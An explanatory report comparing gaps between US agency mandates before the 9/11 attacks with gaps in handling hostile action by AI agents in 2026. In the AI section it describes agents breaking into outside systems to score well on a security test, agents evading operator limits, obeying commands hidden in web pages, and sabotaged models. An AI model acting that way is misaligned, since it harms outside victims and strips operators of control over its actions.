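# Novel threats that fall between government agencies' mandates: from the 9/11 hijackings to hostile action by AI systems

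## What it means for a threat to have no owner

On 11 September 2001, nineteen men working for the Islamist group al Qaeda hijacked four US airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon. The fourth crashed in a field in Pennsylvania after its passengers fought back. Nearly 3,000 people died. Earlier hijackers had mostly wanted to bargain over hostages, but in a suicide hijacking like this one, the hijackers seize an aircraft to crash it into a target.

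*Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report (2004), describes several US officials who had considered the use of aircraft as weapons before the attacks. In August 1999, intelligence analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed a suicide hijacking among the things al Qaeda might do. They judged it unlikely because it gave the hijackers no chance to negotiate the release of prisoners. Planners at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas hit the Pentagon, but dropped the idea as unrealistic and a distraction from their main subject, a war in Korea. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, ran a paper exercise in 1998 about a stolen Learjet full of explosives heading for Washington. A Justice Department lawyer worked on the legal questions of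 shooting down such a plane, apparently on his own initiative.

None of this led to a defence. The FAA came closest to being responsible for one, because Congress had put it in charge of air travel security, but it reacted to specific, credible threats and did not study how well its safeguards would work against hijackers who intended to die. The 9/11 Commission found that no one in the government had taken on the job of warning about weak points inside the United States.

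The same question now arises about artificial intelligence. If an AI system caused serious harm without any person telling it to, which agency would have to stop it?

### Mandates, owners and lead agencies

An agency's mandate is the set of tasks and powers that a law, a presidential order or a charter gives it. Mandates can be narrow. The 9/11 Commission explained in *Counterterrorism Evolves* (2004) that the FBI has no general grant of authority and works under specific statutes. Officials who want to act on a new threat therefore usually have to find a provision that covers it.

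The owner of a threat is the agency that must act on it, has the power to do so, and answers for failure. Agencies often meet only one of these conditions. In 1998 President Clinton made Clarke national coordinator for security, infrastructure protection and counterterrorism, a post that gave him a task but very little power to carry it out. The directive that created the post let him "provide advice" on budgets and coordinate the drafting of guidelines that the agencies would have to agree on among themselves.

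A lead agency is the one that an order or plan names to direct the others in a given kind of incident. It does not necessarily own the threat. The 9/11 Commission (2004) wrote that the CIA "was plainly the lead agency confronting al Qaeda" before the attacks, but the 1947 law that created the CIA had denied it police powers and any internal security function. Once the hijackers were living in the United States, the CIA could do little more than pass on what it knew.

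A gap between mandates is a threat, or a part of the response to it, for which no agency is responsible in practice. The last two words matter, because a statute may seem to cover a danger that nobody is working on. Such a gap can come about in at least three ways, and 2001 supplies an example of each:

- No agency has the task. Foreign intelligence agencies watched for attacks abroad and domestic agencies waited for signs of al Qaeda cells at home, so nobody, the 9/11 Commission concluded, was looking for foreigners on their way to attack inside the country.
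- Several agencies have the task and each relies on another. Attorney General John Ashcroft, the FBI's superior, assumed that the Bureau was doing what it needed to do and did not ask.
- One agency has the task but is prepared for an older form of the threat. The hijacking procedure that the FAA shared with NORAD called for a fighter to follow five miles behind the aircraft and observe.

A threat can lack an owner for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. If no agency has the task, a law or an order can assign it. If officials are relying on one another to act, someone senior enough has to check what each of them is doing, which is tedious. If an agency is ready for the wrong version of the threat, it may need no new powers, only different training, equipment and drills.

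In real cases the three overlap. The Commission noticed that agencies tend to match their capabilities to their mission by "defining away the hardest part of their job". If an agency does this for long enough, nobody owns that part of the job any more, even though the agency's mandate hasn't changed.

### Five functions of an owner

Comparing agencies across twenty-five years takes a common yardstick. The one applied here has five functions:

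- Warning: judging in advance that a kind of attack is possible, and telling the people who could prepare for it.
- Detection: noticing that a particular attack has begun. On 11 September this fell first to air traffic controllers.
- Decision: choosing a response, with the legal authority to choose it. Only the president or the secretary of defense could order the military to shoot down an airliner.
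- Action: carrying out the decision, with people and equipment in the right place.
- Accounting afterwards: establishing what happened, who answers for it, and what has to change.

This is a working list for the comparison. No statute or agency uses it, and someone else could reasonably divide it differently. After Pearl Harbor, US intelligence analysts developed a four-step method against surprise attack. They would imagine how an attack might come, pick out telltale signs, collect information on those signs, and set up defences. Most of that method belongs under warning. The guidance on AI incidents that three federal agencies issued in October 2026 covers preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. In that guidance, recovery means checking that an AI system is properly contained before letting it run again, which counts here as a decision.

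Neither scheme separates decision from action, a distinction that mattered with aircraft because the government had the means to act but no working way to reach a decision. At Clarke's 1998 exercise, Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, but they would first have to go to the President for rules of engagement, and no mechanism existed for doing that.

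### The agencies of 2001

The FBI investigated federal crimes from 56 field offices and judged its performance by arrests, indictments and convictions. Presidential directives issued in 1998 largely left terrorism inside the country to the FBI and its parent, the Justice Department. The CIA collected and analysed intelligence and ran covert operations abroad on the president's authority. It also housed the Counterterrorist Center, where some FBI officials worked alongside CIA officials.

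The FAA had to regulate the safety and security of civil aviation and also promote the aviation industry, and these duties sometimes conflicted. It wrote the security rules, and airlines and airports had to carry them out. Its officials worried more about bombs than hijackers, partly because no one had hijacked a domestic flight in ten years.

The United States and Canada created NORAD as a joint command in 1958 to stop Soviet bombers. Its mission was to defend North American airspace, and the 9/11 Commission noted that this mission did not distinguish between threats from inside and outside. But NORAD's commanders came to see their job as defending against attack from abroad. By September 2001, it had seven alert sites left in the United States, with two fighters at each.

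Clarke chaired the Counterterrorism Security Group, a White House committee of officials from various agencies. National Security Advisor Condoleezza Rice and her deputy, Stephen Hadley, regarded the group as the bridge between foreign and domestic threats, and did not think that coordinating the domestic agencies was their job. The group could call meetings and pass on warnings, but it had no investigators, inspectors or aircraft of its own.

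### The agencies of 2026 and the word "super intelligence"

Some current agency names make sense only in light of a recent change of wording. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory documents. The order, whose text the Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires no changes to regulations or contracts already issued. The president's science adviser has 60 days, until late November, to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

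For now, agencies are using "Super Intelligence" in new documents before it has a legal definition, and the order does not change the wording of statutes. The term is also confusing because, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), researchers have long used "superintelligence" for an AI that surpasses human beings at every task, which today's systems do not. The federal term covers ordinary AI as well. From here on, this report uses "AI" except in official names and quotations.

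The FBI still investigates federal crimes, including computer break-ins. It normally builds cases against a person or organisation that prosecutors can charge.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is part of the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress set up after the 2001 attacks. CISA helps protect civilian government networks and advises the companies that run power, water and similar systems. In June 2026 the president ordered agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of government systems. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists the Secretary of Homeland Security among the officials assigned tasks.

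The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's codes and most sensitive networks. It now has a Super Intelligence Security Center. The law restricts what the NSA may collect on people in the United States, and in 2001 its managers avoided anything domestic.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards but does not regulate. Its AI centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), wrote the October guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), with CISA and the NSA's centre. The guidance sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI systems, one of which is to notify the government.

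Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence in 2004, on the 9/11 Commission's recommendation, to head the US intelligence agencies as a group. The Director sets priorities and brings the agencies' information together, but has no police force or troops. On 4 October 2026 the White House announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the Director.

In the June 2026 order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the President wrote that advanced AI raises security considerations that "require coordinated action" across the government. That is surely true, as it was of terrorism in 1998, but a call for coordination does not establish which agency is accountable if coordination fails.

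### AI agents and hostile action

The AI systems at issue here are mostly agents. Whereas a chatbot produces text for a person to act on, an agent connects the same sort of model to software that lets it run programs, open web pages, send messages or move money. Once someone gives it a goal, the model chooses a step, the software carries it out, and the model receives the result and chooses the next step. This can continue for hours with no person approving each step. NIST, NSA and CISA similarly define agents as systems that "autonomously execute actions in service of a specified goal", and add that one agent system may contain many sub-agents.

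Hostile action by an AI system means harmful action, not instructed by any human, against people or systems. "Hostile" describes what happens to the victim and does not presume that the system has malice, feelings or any awareness of what it is doing. For example, a company might tell an agent to score as highly as it can on a security test, and the agent might break into another firm's computers because the answers are there. Nobody asked for the break-in, but to the firm that was broken into, it looks much like any other attack. The AI breaches of 2026, in which agents under test got into outside organisations' systems, were of this general kind.

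The three agencies use the term "SI control incident" for significant uninstructed actions by one or more agents that get around their operator's limits, whether written or implied. The term only partly overlaps with hostile action. A control incident need not hurt anyone outside the company or involve hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and the misuse of physical machinery. They also define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. Loss of control is more serious, and means that the operator can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what the system does.

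How the agencies define "uninstructed" affects who owns an incident. If a criminal hides commands in a web page and an AI agent obeys them, the agencies treat the result as instructed, because a human adversary was behind it. They treat the actions of a deliberately sabotaged model the same way. The definition is sensible, and in these cases the FBI has a culprit to look for. But it sorts incidents by cause, which investigators often learn last. In the first hours, a victim may know only that something is inside its network. If one agency handled instructed attacks and another handled uninstructed ones, they would need to know which kind they were facing before either could begin.

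The comparison with 2001 concerns whether agencies' mandates leave the same sort of gap between them today. It does not imply that an AI agent resembles al Qaeda.

### Kinds of evidence

The record of 2001 is unusually full because the Commission could read internal documents and question the officials. But the Commission wrote knowing the outcome, and it warned readers about hindsight by quoting the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's remark on Pearl Harbor that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands of threat reports, probably more. Organisation theory and comparison cases (the insurer AIG, small drones, the Year 2000 computer bug) help to distinguish a recurring pattern from bad luck in a single disaster, although writers tend to choose such cases because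 they already know how they ended.

There is less evidence about AI threats. Statutes and charters show only what an agency is permitted or required to do. The 2026 breaches show what companies and officials did under real conditions, but they are few and all fall within one year. Exercises and expert studies can cover events that have not happened yet, but participants know that nothing is at stake. Even a good exercise may change nothing. Clarke's 1998 exercise exposed the missing route to the President but ended without a clear resolution. Past reorganisations give some idea of whether new agencies close old gaps, though nobody can know what would have happened without them.

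These kinds of evidence can also contradict one another. In August 2001, NORAD's mission indicated that an attack from inside American airspace had an owner. Its exercises, which assumed that the aircraft would come from overseas, suggested that it did not, and they were the better guide to what happened in September.

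## The 9/11 Commission on foreign and domestic warning in 2001

Most of the public record of the warnings in 2001 comes from one official inquiry, the 9/11 Commission. Congress and President George W. Bush created it by law in November 2002, and it published its final report in July 2004. Its five Republican and five Democratic members had more than 2.5 million pages of documents to work from, and they and their staff interviewed over 1,200 people in ten countries. The Commission said in its preface that it did not aim to assign individual blame, and acknowledged that it must have missed some witnesses and documents.

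The commissioners used the documents to correct what officials remembered. George Tenet, who headed the CIA, and Cofer Black, who ran its Counterterrorist Center, had told Congress that the FBI knew from the start about an important identification of an al Qaeda suspect. The files showed that the FBI's main investigators had not known about it. Where there were no documents, the commissioners sometimes left disputes unresolved. The FBI's acting director, Thomas Pickard, said that Attorney General John Ashcroft told him he did not want to hear about the threats anymore, but Ashcroft denied it. The evidence about the plotters is weaker than the evidence about the agencies. The New York Review of Books reported that Tenet refused to let the commissioners question captured al Qaeda members, so they had to rely on intelligence reports of what the prisoners had said.

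### Warnings from March to August 2001

The 9/11 Commission's chapter *The System Was Blinking Red*, named after Tenet's description of the summer of 2001, describes how warnings reached officials. The CIA put its most important items into the President's Daily Brief, which only a handful of senior officials saw. The attorney general, the FBI director and Richard Clarke received a second digest that covered similar topics, usually in less detail. Clarke and his staff saw much other reporting on terrorism, but not the information that the CIA, the FBI and the NSA kept to themselves.

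The reporting increased sharply in the spring. On 13 April the FBI asked its field offices for anything they had on the current activities of Sunni extremists, but did not suggest there might be a threat inside the country. In May a caller to a US embassy warned that supporters of Osama bin Laden, al Qaeda's leader, were planning an attack in the United States with high explosives. Clarke's Counterterrorism Security Group put the call at the top of its agenda, but nobody could corroborate it. On 12 June the CIA passed on a report that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who turned out to have planned the September attacks, was recruiting people to travel to the United States and meet colleagues already there. But most of the specific reports concerned places abroad, such as Saudi Arabia, Israel and Yemen.

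The government reacted quickly overseas. In late June, commanders put US troops in six countries on the highest alert, the Fifth Fleet left port in Bahrain, and the State Department closed the embassy in Yemen. The CIA pressed foreign governments to break up al Qaeda cells, and operations followed in 20 countries. Clarke wrote to Condoleezza Rice on 28 June that the signs of attack planning "had reached a crescendo".

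In the United States, the response was largely messages and meetings. On 2 July the FBI's Counterterrorism Division wrote to federal agencies and state and local police that the volume of threat reporting pointed to possible attacks on American targets abroad. The division said it had "no information indicating a credible threat of terrorist attack in the United States", though it could not rule one out. It asked recipients to be extremely vigilant and report suspicious activity, but suggested no specific steps to prevent an attack.

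On 5 July Clarke brought together officials from the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS), the FAA, the Coast Guard, the Secret Service, the Customs Service and the FBI to hear a CIA briefing. Attendees said they were told not to disseminate what they heard, which they took to mean that they could brief their superiors but not send advisories to the field. But an official of the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body to which Clarke's group belonged, recalled that attendees were asked to take the information back to their agencies and "do what you can" with it, within the secrecy rules. The INS representative asked for a summary to share with field offices but never received one.

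Clarke gave a different account in an email to Rice four days after the attacks, saying the domestic agencies had known that his group expected a major al Qaeda attack, possibly in the United States. Both accounts may be true, since an agency can know that the White House is worried and still have nothing it is allowed to pass on to an airport inspector. Nobody at the meeting asked the agencies what they planned to do.

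Also on 5 July, the CIA told Ashcroft that a significant attack was imminent and that he could expect little further warning, but it discussed only threats outside the United States. On 9 July, apparently as a result of Clarke's meeting, 37 officials from 27 agencies and organisations attended a briefing of the federal building security committee about protecting the government's own offices. The speakers urged "extreme vigilance" and left each official to decide whether their agency needed better protection.

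Pickard held a conference call with the heads of the FBI field offices on 19 July. He mentioned that they should have evidence response teams ready to move in case of an attack, but he didn't ask them to find out whether anyone was plotting one. Readying these teams was preparation for accounting afterwards, which is one of the five functions of an owner and one that the FBI performed very well.

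Bush had asked his briefers several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. The CIA answered with an article in the President's Daily Brief of 6 August, titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It was the 36th item that year on bin Laden or al Qaeda, and the first about a possible attack at home. Much of it was history, going back to bin Laden's television interviews in 1997. But the article also mentioned about 70 FBI investigations that the Bureau considered related to bin Laden, and recent suspicious activity "consistent with preparations for hijackings or other types of attacks", including surveillance of federal buildings in New York.

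Bush told the commissioners that he read the article as historical and found the 70 investigations heartening. He said that if his advisers had told him of a cell in the United States, they would have moved to deal with it. The CIA had simply repeated the FBI's figure of 70, and the 9/11 Commission wrote that "No one looked behind the curtain." The next day's wider digest kept the headline but omitted the hijackings, the surveillance in New York and the 70 investigations. Neither Clarke's group nor any other NSC body met to discuss the article. The commissioners found no sign that the President and his top advisers again discussed a possible al Qaeda attack inside the country before 11 September.

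### The gap between foreign and domestic threats

The 9/11 Commission wrote that the attacks "fell into the void between the foreign and domestic threats". Foreign intelligence agencies expected al Qaeda to strike overseas, while domestic agencies were concerned with sleeper cells, groups already settled in the United States and ready to act on orders. The hijackers were foreigners who had entered the country to attack it, and neither set of agencies was looking for them.

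The law explains only part of this. The FBI alone was responsible for gathering intelligence on terrorism inside the country, so the rules in 2001 did assign at least the domestic half of the problem to an agency. In practice, the Bureau worked case by case. The 9/11 Commission wrote that law enforcement could be effective only once investigators had identified particular people, a plot had formed, or an attack had already happened. The FBI had never completed an assessment of the overall terrorist threat to the United States. It also had reason to be cautious, because a broad search for foreigners who might be planning an attack would have resembled work that had got it into trouble before. Investigations in the 1970s had exposed its spying on political figures, including Martin Luther King, and since 1976 attorneys general had issued guidelines to regulate its domestic intelligence work.

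The agencies that operated abroad had also been through alerts like this before. Roger Cressey, of Clarke's staff, said they had a "playbook" and needed no instructions. The domestic agencies had no such plan, and no one, including the NSC, told them to write one. Rice understood that the FBI had ordered its field offices to increase surveillance of suspected terrorists and talk to informants. The FBI could find no record of such an order except its April message, which asked for information but not surveillance. Dale Watson, its head of counterterrorism, felt sure that something was going to happen. He told the 9/11 Commission he wished that 500 analysts had been looking at bin Laden instead of two.

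When a threat report named no location, officials presumed that the attack would come overseas. This was reasonable, since al Qaeda had struck two US embassies in East Africa in 1998 and the destroyer USS *Cole* in Yemen in October 2000. The FBI made the same presumption in each advisory it issued in the summer of 2001, while noting that an attack in the United States was possible.

### Where the leads stopped

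Meanwhile, lower-level agency staff were handling leads on actual members of al Qaeda. Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi were two of the five hijackers on the airliner that hit the Pentagon. In late 1999 the NSA analysed communications linked to a "Khalid" and a "Nawaf". It could have worked out Hazmi's full name from its own database, but the 9/11 Commission found that it did not regard researching identities as its job and waited for another agency to ask.

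In January 2000 the CIA followed Mihdhar to a gathering in Kuala Lumpur and learned that he had a US visa. It did not tell the FBI about the visa or put him on the State Department's terrorist watchlist. The CIA lost track of the travellers in Bangkok, and on 15 January Mihdhar and Hazmi landed in Los Angeles. A cable reporting Hazmi's flight arrived in March. Several people in the CIA's bin Laden unit opened it, but the officer who had been following the case was by then working on other things, and no one acted on it.

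A year later, an informant shared by the CIA and FBI identified a man photographed in Kuala Lumpur as Khallad, who had helped direct the *Cole* bombing. That made Mihdhar, who was at the same gathering, look much more suspicious. Tenet and Black wrongly believed the FBI had known about the identification. The informant spoke almost no English, and the CIA officer who interviewed him usually did not translate for the FBI agent who was present. The officer recorded the identification in internal reports that the FBI could not see. He and the agent were on friendly terms, and the 9/11 Commission did not blame rivalry for the failure to share it.

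On 11 June 2001 an FBI analyst, whom the commissioners call "Jane", showed some of the Kuala Lumpur photographs to the New York agents investigating the *Cole* bombing. She had read NSA reports that would have interested them, but the reports carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without the Justice Department's permission. A CIA analyst at the meeting, "Dave", knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's trip to Los Angeles. Nobody asked him about them, and he did not believe he had the authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Jane assumed he would have volunteered anything useful. Two days later Mihdhar got a new visa. He flew to New York on 4 July, when officials had particularly feared an attack.

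"Mary", an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA, found the two men's trail again that summer by reviewing the Kuala Lumpur material, which a colleague had asked her to do in her free time. On 21 August she found the cable about Hazmi and understood at once what it meant. The next day the INS told her and Jane that Mihdhar had entered the country in July. Both men were on the watchlist by 24 August. On 28 August Jane sent the New York office a written request to find Mihdhar, labelled "Routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond.

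The search then ran into what officials called "the wall", a set of barriers between intelligence and criminal investigators. A 1978 law let the government get special warrants to watch foreign agents in the United States. Courts read it as requiring that the main purpose be foreign intelligence, so that prosecutors could not use these warrants to avoid the stricter rules for criminal cases. In 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures for passing such intelligence from the FBI to prosecutors. The procedures regulated sharing but also required it. According to the 9/11 Commission, officials misunderstood them almost immediately. The Justice Department office that applied for the warrants made itself the only channel to prosecutors, and the FBI's deputy director told agents that too much sharing could damage their careers. Agents came to believe that they could not share any intelligence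 with colleagues on criminal cases, even those in the same squad.

One of the *Cole* agents read Jane's request and wanted to help. She told him he could not, because he was a criminal investigator, and that he had to destroy his copy. He wrote back angrily that "someday someone will die". He could in fact have joined the search, because the FBI was looking for Mihdhar in connection with the *Cole* bombing, which was already under criminal investigation, and the NSA had approved the release of its information. Instead the FBI assigned the search to a single agent who had never had a counterterrorism lead before. He checked some New York records and a hotel, and on 11 September he sent a request to Los Angeles.

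The FBI kept the experienced agent out because of a rule that did not exist, at least not in the form Jane described. The gap came from what people at the Bureau believed about their legal powers, so a study of the FBI's actual powers in 2001 would not have revealed it.

Another lead stalled inside the FBI and never reached the wall. In July an agent in Phoenix suggested in a memo to headquarters that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. He recommended listing the schools, contacting them, talking to the intelligence agencies and seeking visa information on applicants. Headquarters did none of this, and the managers he had addressed the memo to did not see it until after the attacks. The agent was thinking of bombs on aircraft rather than suicide pilots. The 9/11 Commission did not think that quick action on his memo would have uncovered the plot, but it might have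 made headquarters more receptive to the next report about a flight student.

That report came from Minneapolis in August. Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen who knew little about flying, was training on a Boeing 747 simulator. The local FBI agent believed that he was an Islamist extremist and might be planning to hijack an aircraft. The INS arrested him for overstaying his visa, but the Minneapolis agents also wanted to search his laptop. FBI headquarters did not think they had enough evidence for a criminal warrant. An intelligence warrant required a link to a foreign power, and when the French government connected Moussaoui to a rebel leader in Chechnya, headquarters decided that the link was insufficient. When a Minneapolis supervisor told a headquarters agent that he was trying to stop someone from flying a plane into the World Trade Center, the agent replied that this was not going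 to happen.

Tenet learned of Moussaoui's arrest on 23 August, in a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He regarded it as an FBI case and did not discuss it with the FBI or the White House. On 4 September the FBI told the FAA and several other agencies about Moussaoui but left out the Minneapolis agent's view that he planned a hijacking. Pickard first heard of the arrest on 11 September. Two days later the British government passed on intelligence that Moussaoui had attended an al Qaeda training camp, which would have settled the argument about the warrant.

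A similar but smaller gap existed within the CIA. Because Khalid Sheikh Mohammed was already under indictment, the Counterterrorist Center had given his case to a branch that tracked down fugitives. When reports came in that needed analysis, no unit was responsible for working out what they meant. On 28 August the bin Laden unit received a cable giving Mohammed's nickname, "Mukhtar", but no one connected it to the reports about a Mukhtar that the CIA had been studying since April.

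### Who was managing the case

The 9/11 Commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe medicines, with no attending physician to make them work as a team. When the commission asked who had been managing the Mihdhar case, James Pavitt, the CIA's deputy director for operations, answered that everyone involved had been responsible. He said that the field offices led, headquarters supported them, and the Counterterrorist Center kept track of the different parts of the operation. Black remembered the case as one operation among many. The head of the al Qaeda unit did not think it was his job to tell people what to do. On 14 January 2000 he assured his superiors that officials were still tracking the men, but the commission found no evidence that anyone had tracked them after they reached Bangkok.

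Under such an arrangement, no office was required to act, although each could have, and none would be held accountable if investigators lost the trail.

Senior officials had the same difficulty. In December 1998 Tenet had sent a memo declaring "We are at war" and demanding that the intelligence agencies spare no effort against al Qaeda. The director of the NSA thought it applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials thought it was for the other agencies, since they believed the CIA was already doing all it could. Tenet was nominally in charge of all the agencies but did not control their budgets. He also had no say over the FBI's domestic investigations, and the FBI's director hardly communicated with President Clinton. In 2001, then, senior officials had alarming threat reports with few details, while the people with details about Mihdhar, the flight schools and Moussaoui did not connect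 those details with the reports.

Critics have asked whether "nobody was in charge" was the commission's finding or a compromise among its members. In *Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005), Richard Posner, then a federal judge, argued that the members could agree unanimously only by appearing to blame the Clinton and Bush administrations equally. He also thought that they had described a managerial problem but recommended new structures, when the sensible response was to change the managers. Petersen (2017), a CIA veteran who regards Tenet as a friend, summarizes the book in *Reflections on Readings on 9/11, Iraq WMD, and Detention and Interrogation Program*. Richard Falkenrath, a former deputy homeland security adviser to Bush, praised the history in his review of the commission's report but complained that the report did not identify which officials were responsible.

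This is a fair criticism of how the inquiry apportioned blame. It weakens the account of the Mihdhar case less, since that account rests on dated cables and on managers' own statements that directing the case was not their job. Better managers might have directed it anyway, but the government has not really assigned a task to anyone if it gets done only when an unusually energetic person holds the post.

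### Hindsight and inevitable surprise

The Phoenix memo is easy to pick out from the mass of other paper in hindsight, but Wohlstetter wrote in the passage the 9/11 Commission quoted that before the event a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings". Much of the record from 2001 fits her description. The commissioners could not be certain that the summer's threat reports were related to the September attacks. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, wondered whether bin Laden was merely testing American reactions. When 4 July passed quietly, officials had no good way to tell whether they had disrupted an attack, al Qaeda had postponed it, or there had never been one.

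The objection of hindsight is weaker in the Mihdhar case, because some people recognised the warning signs before the attacks. In May 2001 a CIA official re-reading old cables concluded that "something bad was definitely up". Mary saw why Hazmi's flight mattered as soon as she found the cable, but the search still went out as routine.

Some scholars doubt that any arrangement of agencies could prevent such surprises. The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that many causes of intelligence failure are dilemmas with no solution. Leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it, and the usual remedies, such as consolidating agencies or appointing a devil's advocate, create new problems while solving old ones. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, describes the paradox in Betts's work that failures are inevitable even though there will always be accurate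 signals in the system before a major one. If so, the list of ten missed opportunities in the Commission's report proves less than it seems to, because investigators could compile a similar list after any surprise attack.

Posner agreed that surprise attacks "cannot be reliably prevented, though some can be", and wrote that governments can deter others or limit the damage. A weak attacker with an unlikely plan has the best chance, because both the weakness and the unlikelihood lead the victim to discount the danger. This description fits al Qaeda in 2001 fairly well. Anderson (2005), in *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks*, recommended the book and called its message "frankly pessimistic": prevention has strong limits, and the United States has probably reached them already.

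Tenet similarly believed that even if the government had put Mihdhar and Hazmi on the watchlist in time, searched Moussaoui's belongings and shared the Phoenix memo, it would only have delayed an attack. According to Petersen, Tenet thought al Qaeda would have replaced Mihdhar and Hazmi, as it had replaced another recruit who could not get a visa.

The 9/11 Commission did not think that watchlisting alone would have prevented the attacks, and neither Mihdhar nor Hazmi was a pilot. But it rejected the claim of many FBI witnesses that agents who found Mihdhar could only have followed him onto the plane. Agents could have held both men on immigration charges or as material witnesses in the *Cole* case, and the arrests alone might have derailed the plan. Publicity about Moussaoui might also have derailed it. These are guesses about how al Qaeda would have reacted, and the commissioners could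 not question the prisoners best placed to know.

The Commission's better reply is that the methods US intelligence had developed against surprise attack after Pearl Harbor "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried." The Counterterrorist Center had not studied how an enemy might use an aircraft as a weapon. It had therefore drawn up no list of warning signs, such as terrorist suspects learning to fly large jets, and no one had asked the FBI to look out for them. When the reports from Phoenix and Minneapolis arrived, it was no one's job to look for such signs. Betts and Posner may well be right about the limits of warning when people do it properly, but the summer of 2001 is not a good test because hardly anyone was working on warning of this kind of attack.

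The government had also responded better to threats in late 1999. That December, Jordan arrested 16 al Qaeda members who were planning bombings, and a US customs inspector caught Ahmed Ressam bringing in explosives from Canada for an attack on Los Angeles airport. For a few weeks the FBI shared information freely, and threat reports reached airport managers and local police who had never received them before. The agencies had the same mandates as in 2001, and the wall between intelligence and criminal investigations already existed, so neither made cooperation impossible.

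But the circumstances were unusual, because the public was already nervous about computer failures at the turn of the year and Ressam's arrest was front-page news. The effort was also hard to sustain. It used up the Counterterrorist Center's money for 2000, as Petersen notes, and exhausted the staff. The head of the CIA's al Qaeda unit acknowledged that they had perhaps relaxed a little once the alert was over, and they lost track of Mihdhar in Bangkok during those weeks.

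## The 9/11 Commission on aviation security and air defence

The airline had marked Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi for extra scrutiny before they went through an airport checkpoint on the morning of 11 September 2001. A computer program had selected Mihdhar, and the airline had selected Hazmi because his identification was inadequate. Under FAA rules, selection affected only checked luggage, which the airline would scan for explosives or hold back until the passenger had boarded. Neither man had checked a bag. According to the 9/11 Commission staff paper *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks*, the rule reflected the FAA's view that the biggest risk to domestic flights was a bomb planted by someone who did not intend to die.

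The FAA had thought about hijackers who did intend to die, and so had several other agencies.

### Aircraft as weapons before 2001

By the late 1990s it was plausible that terrorists would use an aircraft as a weapon. Al Qaeda and other groups had already used suicide truck bombs, and the 9/11 Commission lists several reports that involved aircraft. In 1994 an Algerian group hijacked an airliner, most likely to blow it up over Paris but possibly to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. In 1995 a man involved in a plot to bomb airliners from Manila told the Philippine authorities that he and his partner had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In August 1998 US intelligence heard that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center. A month later, a man walked into an American consulate in East Asia with a story about flying an aircraft full of explosives into a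 US city. Nobody could corroborate either of the 1998 reports.

Richard Clarke had worried about attacks from the air since at least the 1996 Olympics in Atlanta. When the Defense Department declined to contribute to an air defence plan for the Games, he tried to build one with resources from the Treasury Department, which then included the Secret Service. The Secret Service kept working on airborne threats to Washington, and Clarke designed his 1998 exercise to show that this was not enough. In the scenario, terrorists seized a Learjet on the ground in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and took off for the capital.

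After the exercise, no one was given the job of setting up the missing route to the President. Clarke could put the question to the Pentagon, the FAA and the Secret Service, but he could not order any of them to answer it. He told the 9/11 Commission that he knew of the danger more from Tom Clancy's novels than from intelligence agencies' warnings.

In 1999 the golfer Payne Stewart's plane flew on after everyone aboard had lost consciousness. NORAD received authority to shoot it down, according to a note in the 9/11 Commission report that cites an interview with General Richard Myers, NORAD's commander at the time. NORAD did not use the authority. So officials could decide what to do about a single aircraft if it stayed in the air long enough, but they did this case by case.

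The FAA's security office had been considering suicide hijackings since at least March 1998. Its August 1999 paper called one "an option of last resort", which was an understandable conclusion from the available reporting. In December 1998, President Clinton's daily intelligence brief had reported that bin Laden was involved in planning a hijacking to free prisoners, including Omar Abdel Rahman, the "Blind Sheikh". The analysts inferred al Qaeda's method from that aim, since hijackers who want prisoners released need to negotiate, and a suicide hijacking would give them no chance to do so. The CIA might have corrected the analysts, but it wrote no assessments of hijacking scenarios.

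In 2000 and early 2001 the FAA gave airlines and airports a presentation that played down the threat because "we have no indication that any group is currently thinking in that direction". This was weak reassurance, since nobody was looking for such indications. The FAA's administrator, Jane Garvey, and her deputy did not routinely read the daily intelligence, and the 9/11 Commission found that the agency's intelligence unit had little part in making policy. The FAA reacted only to specific threats, so it was never going to make a new rule for a scenario that its own analysts had called unlikely.

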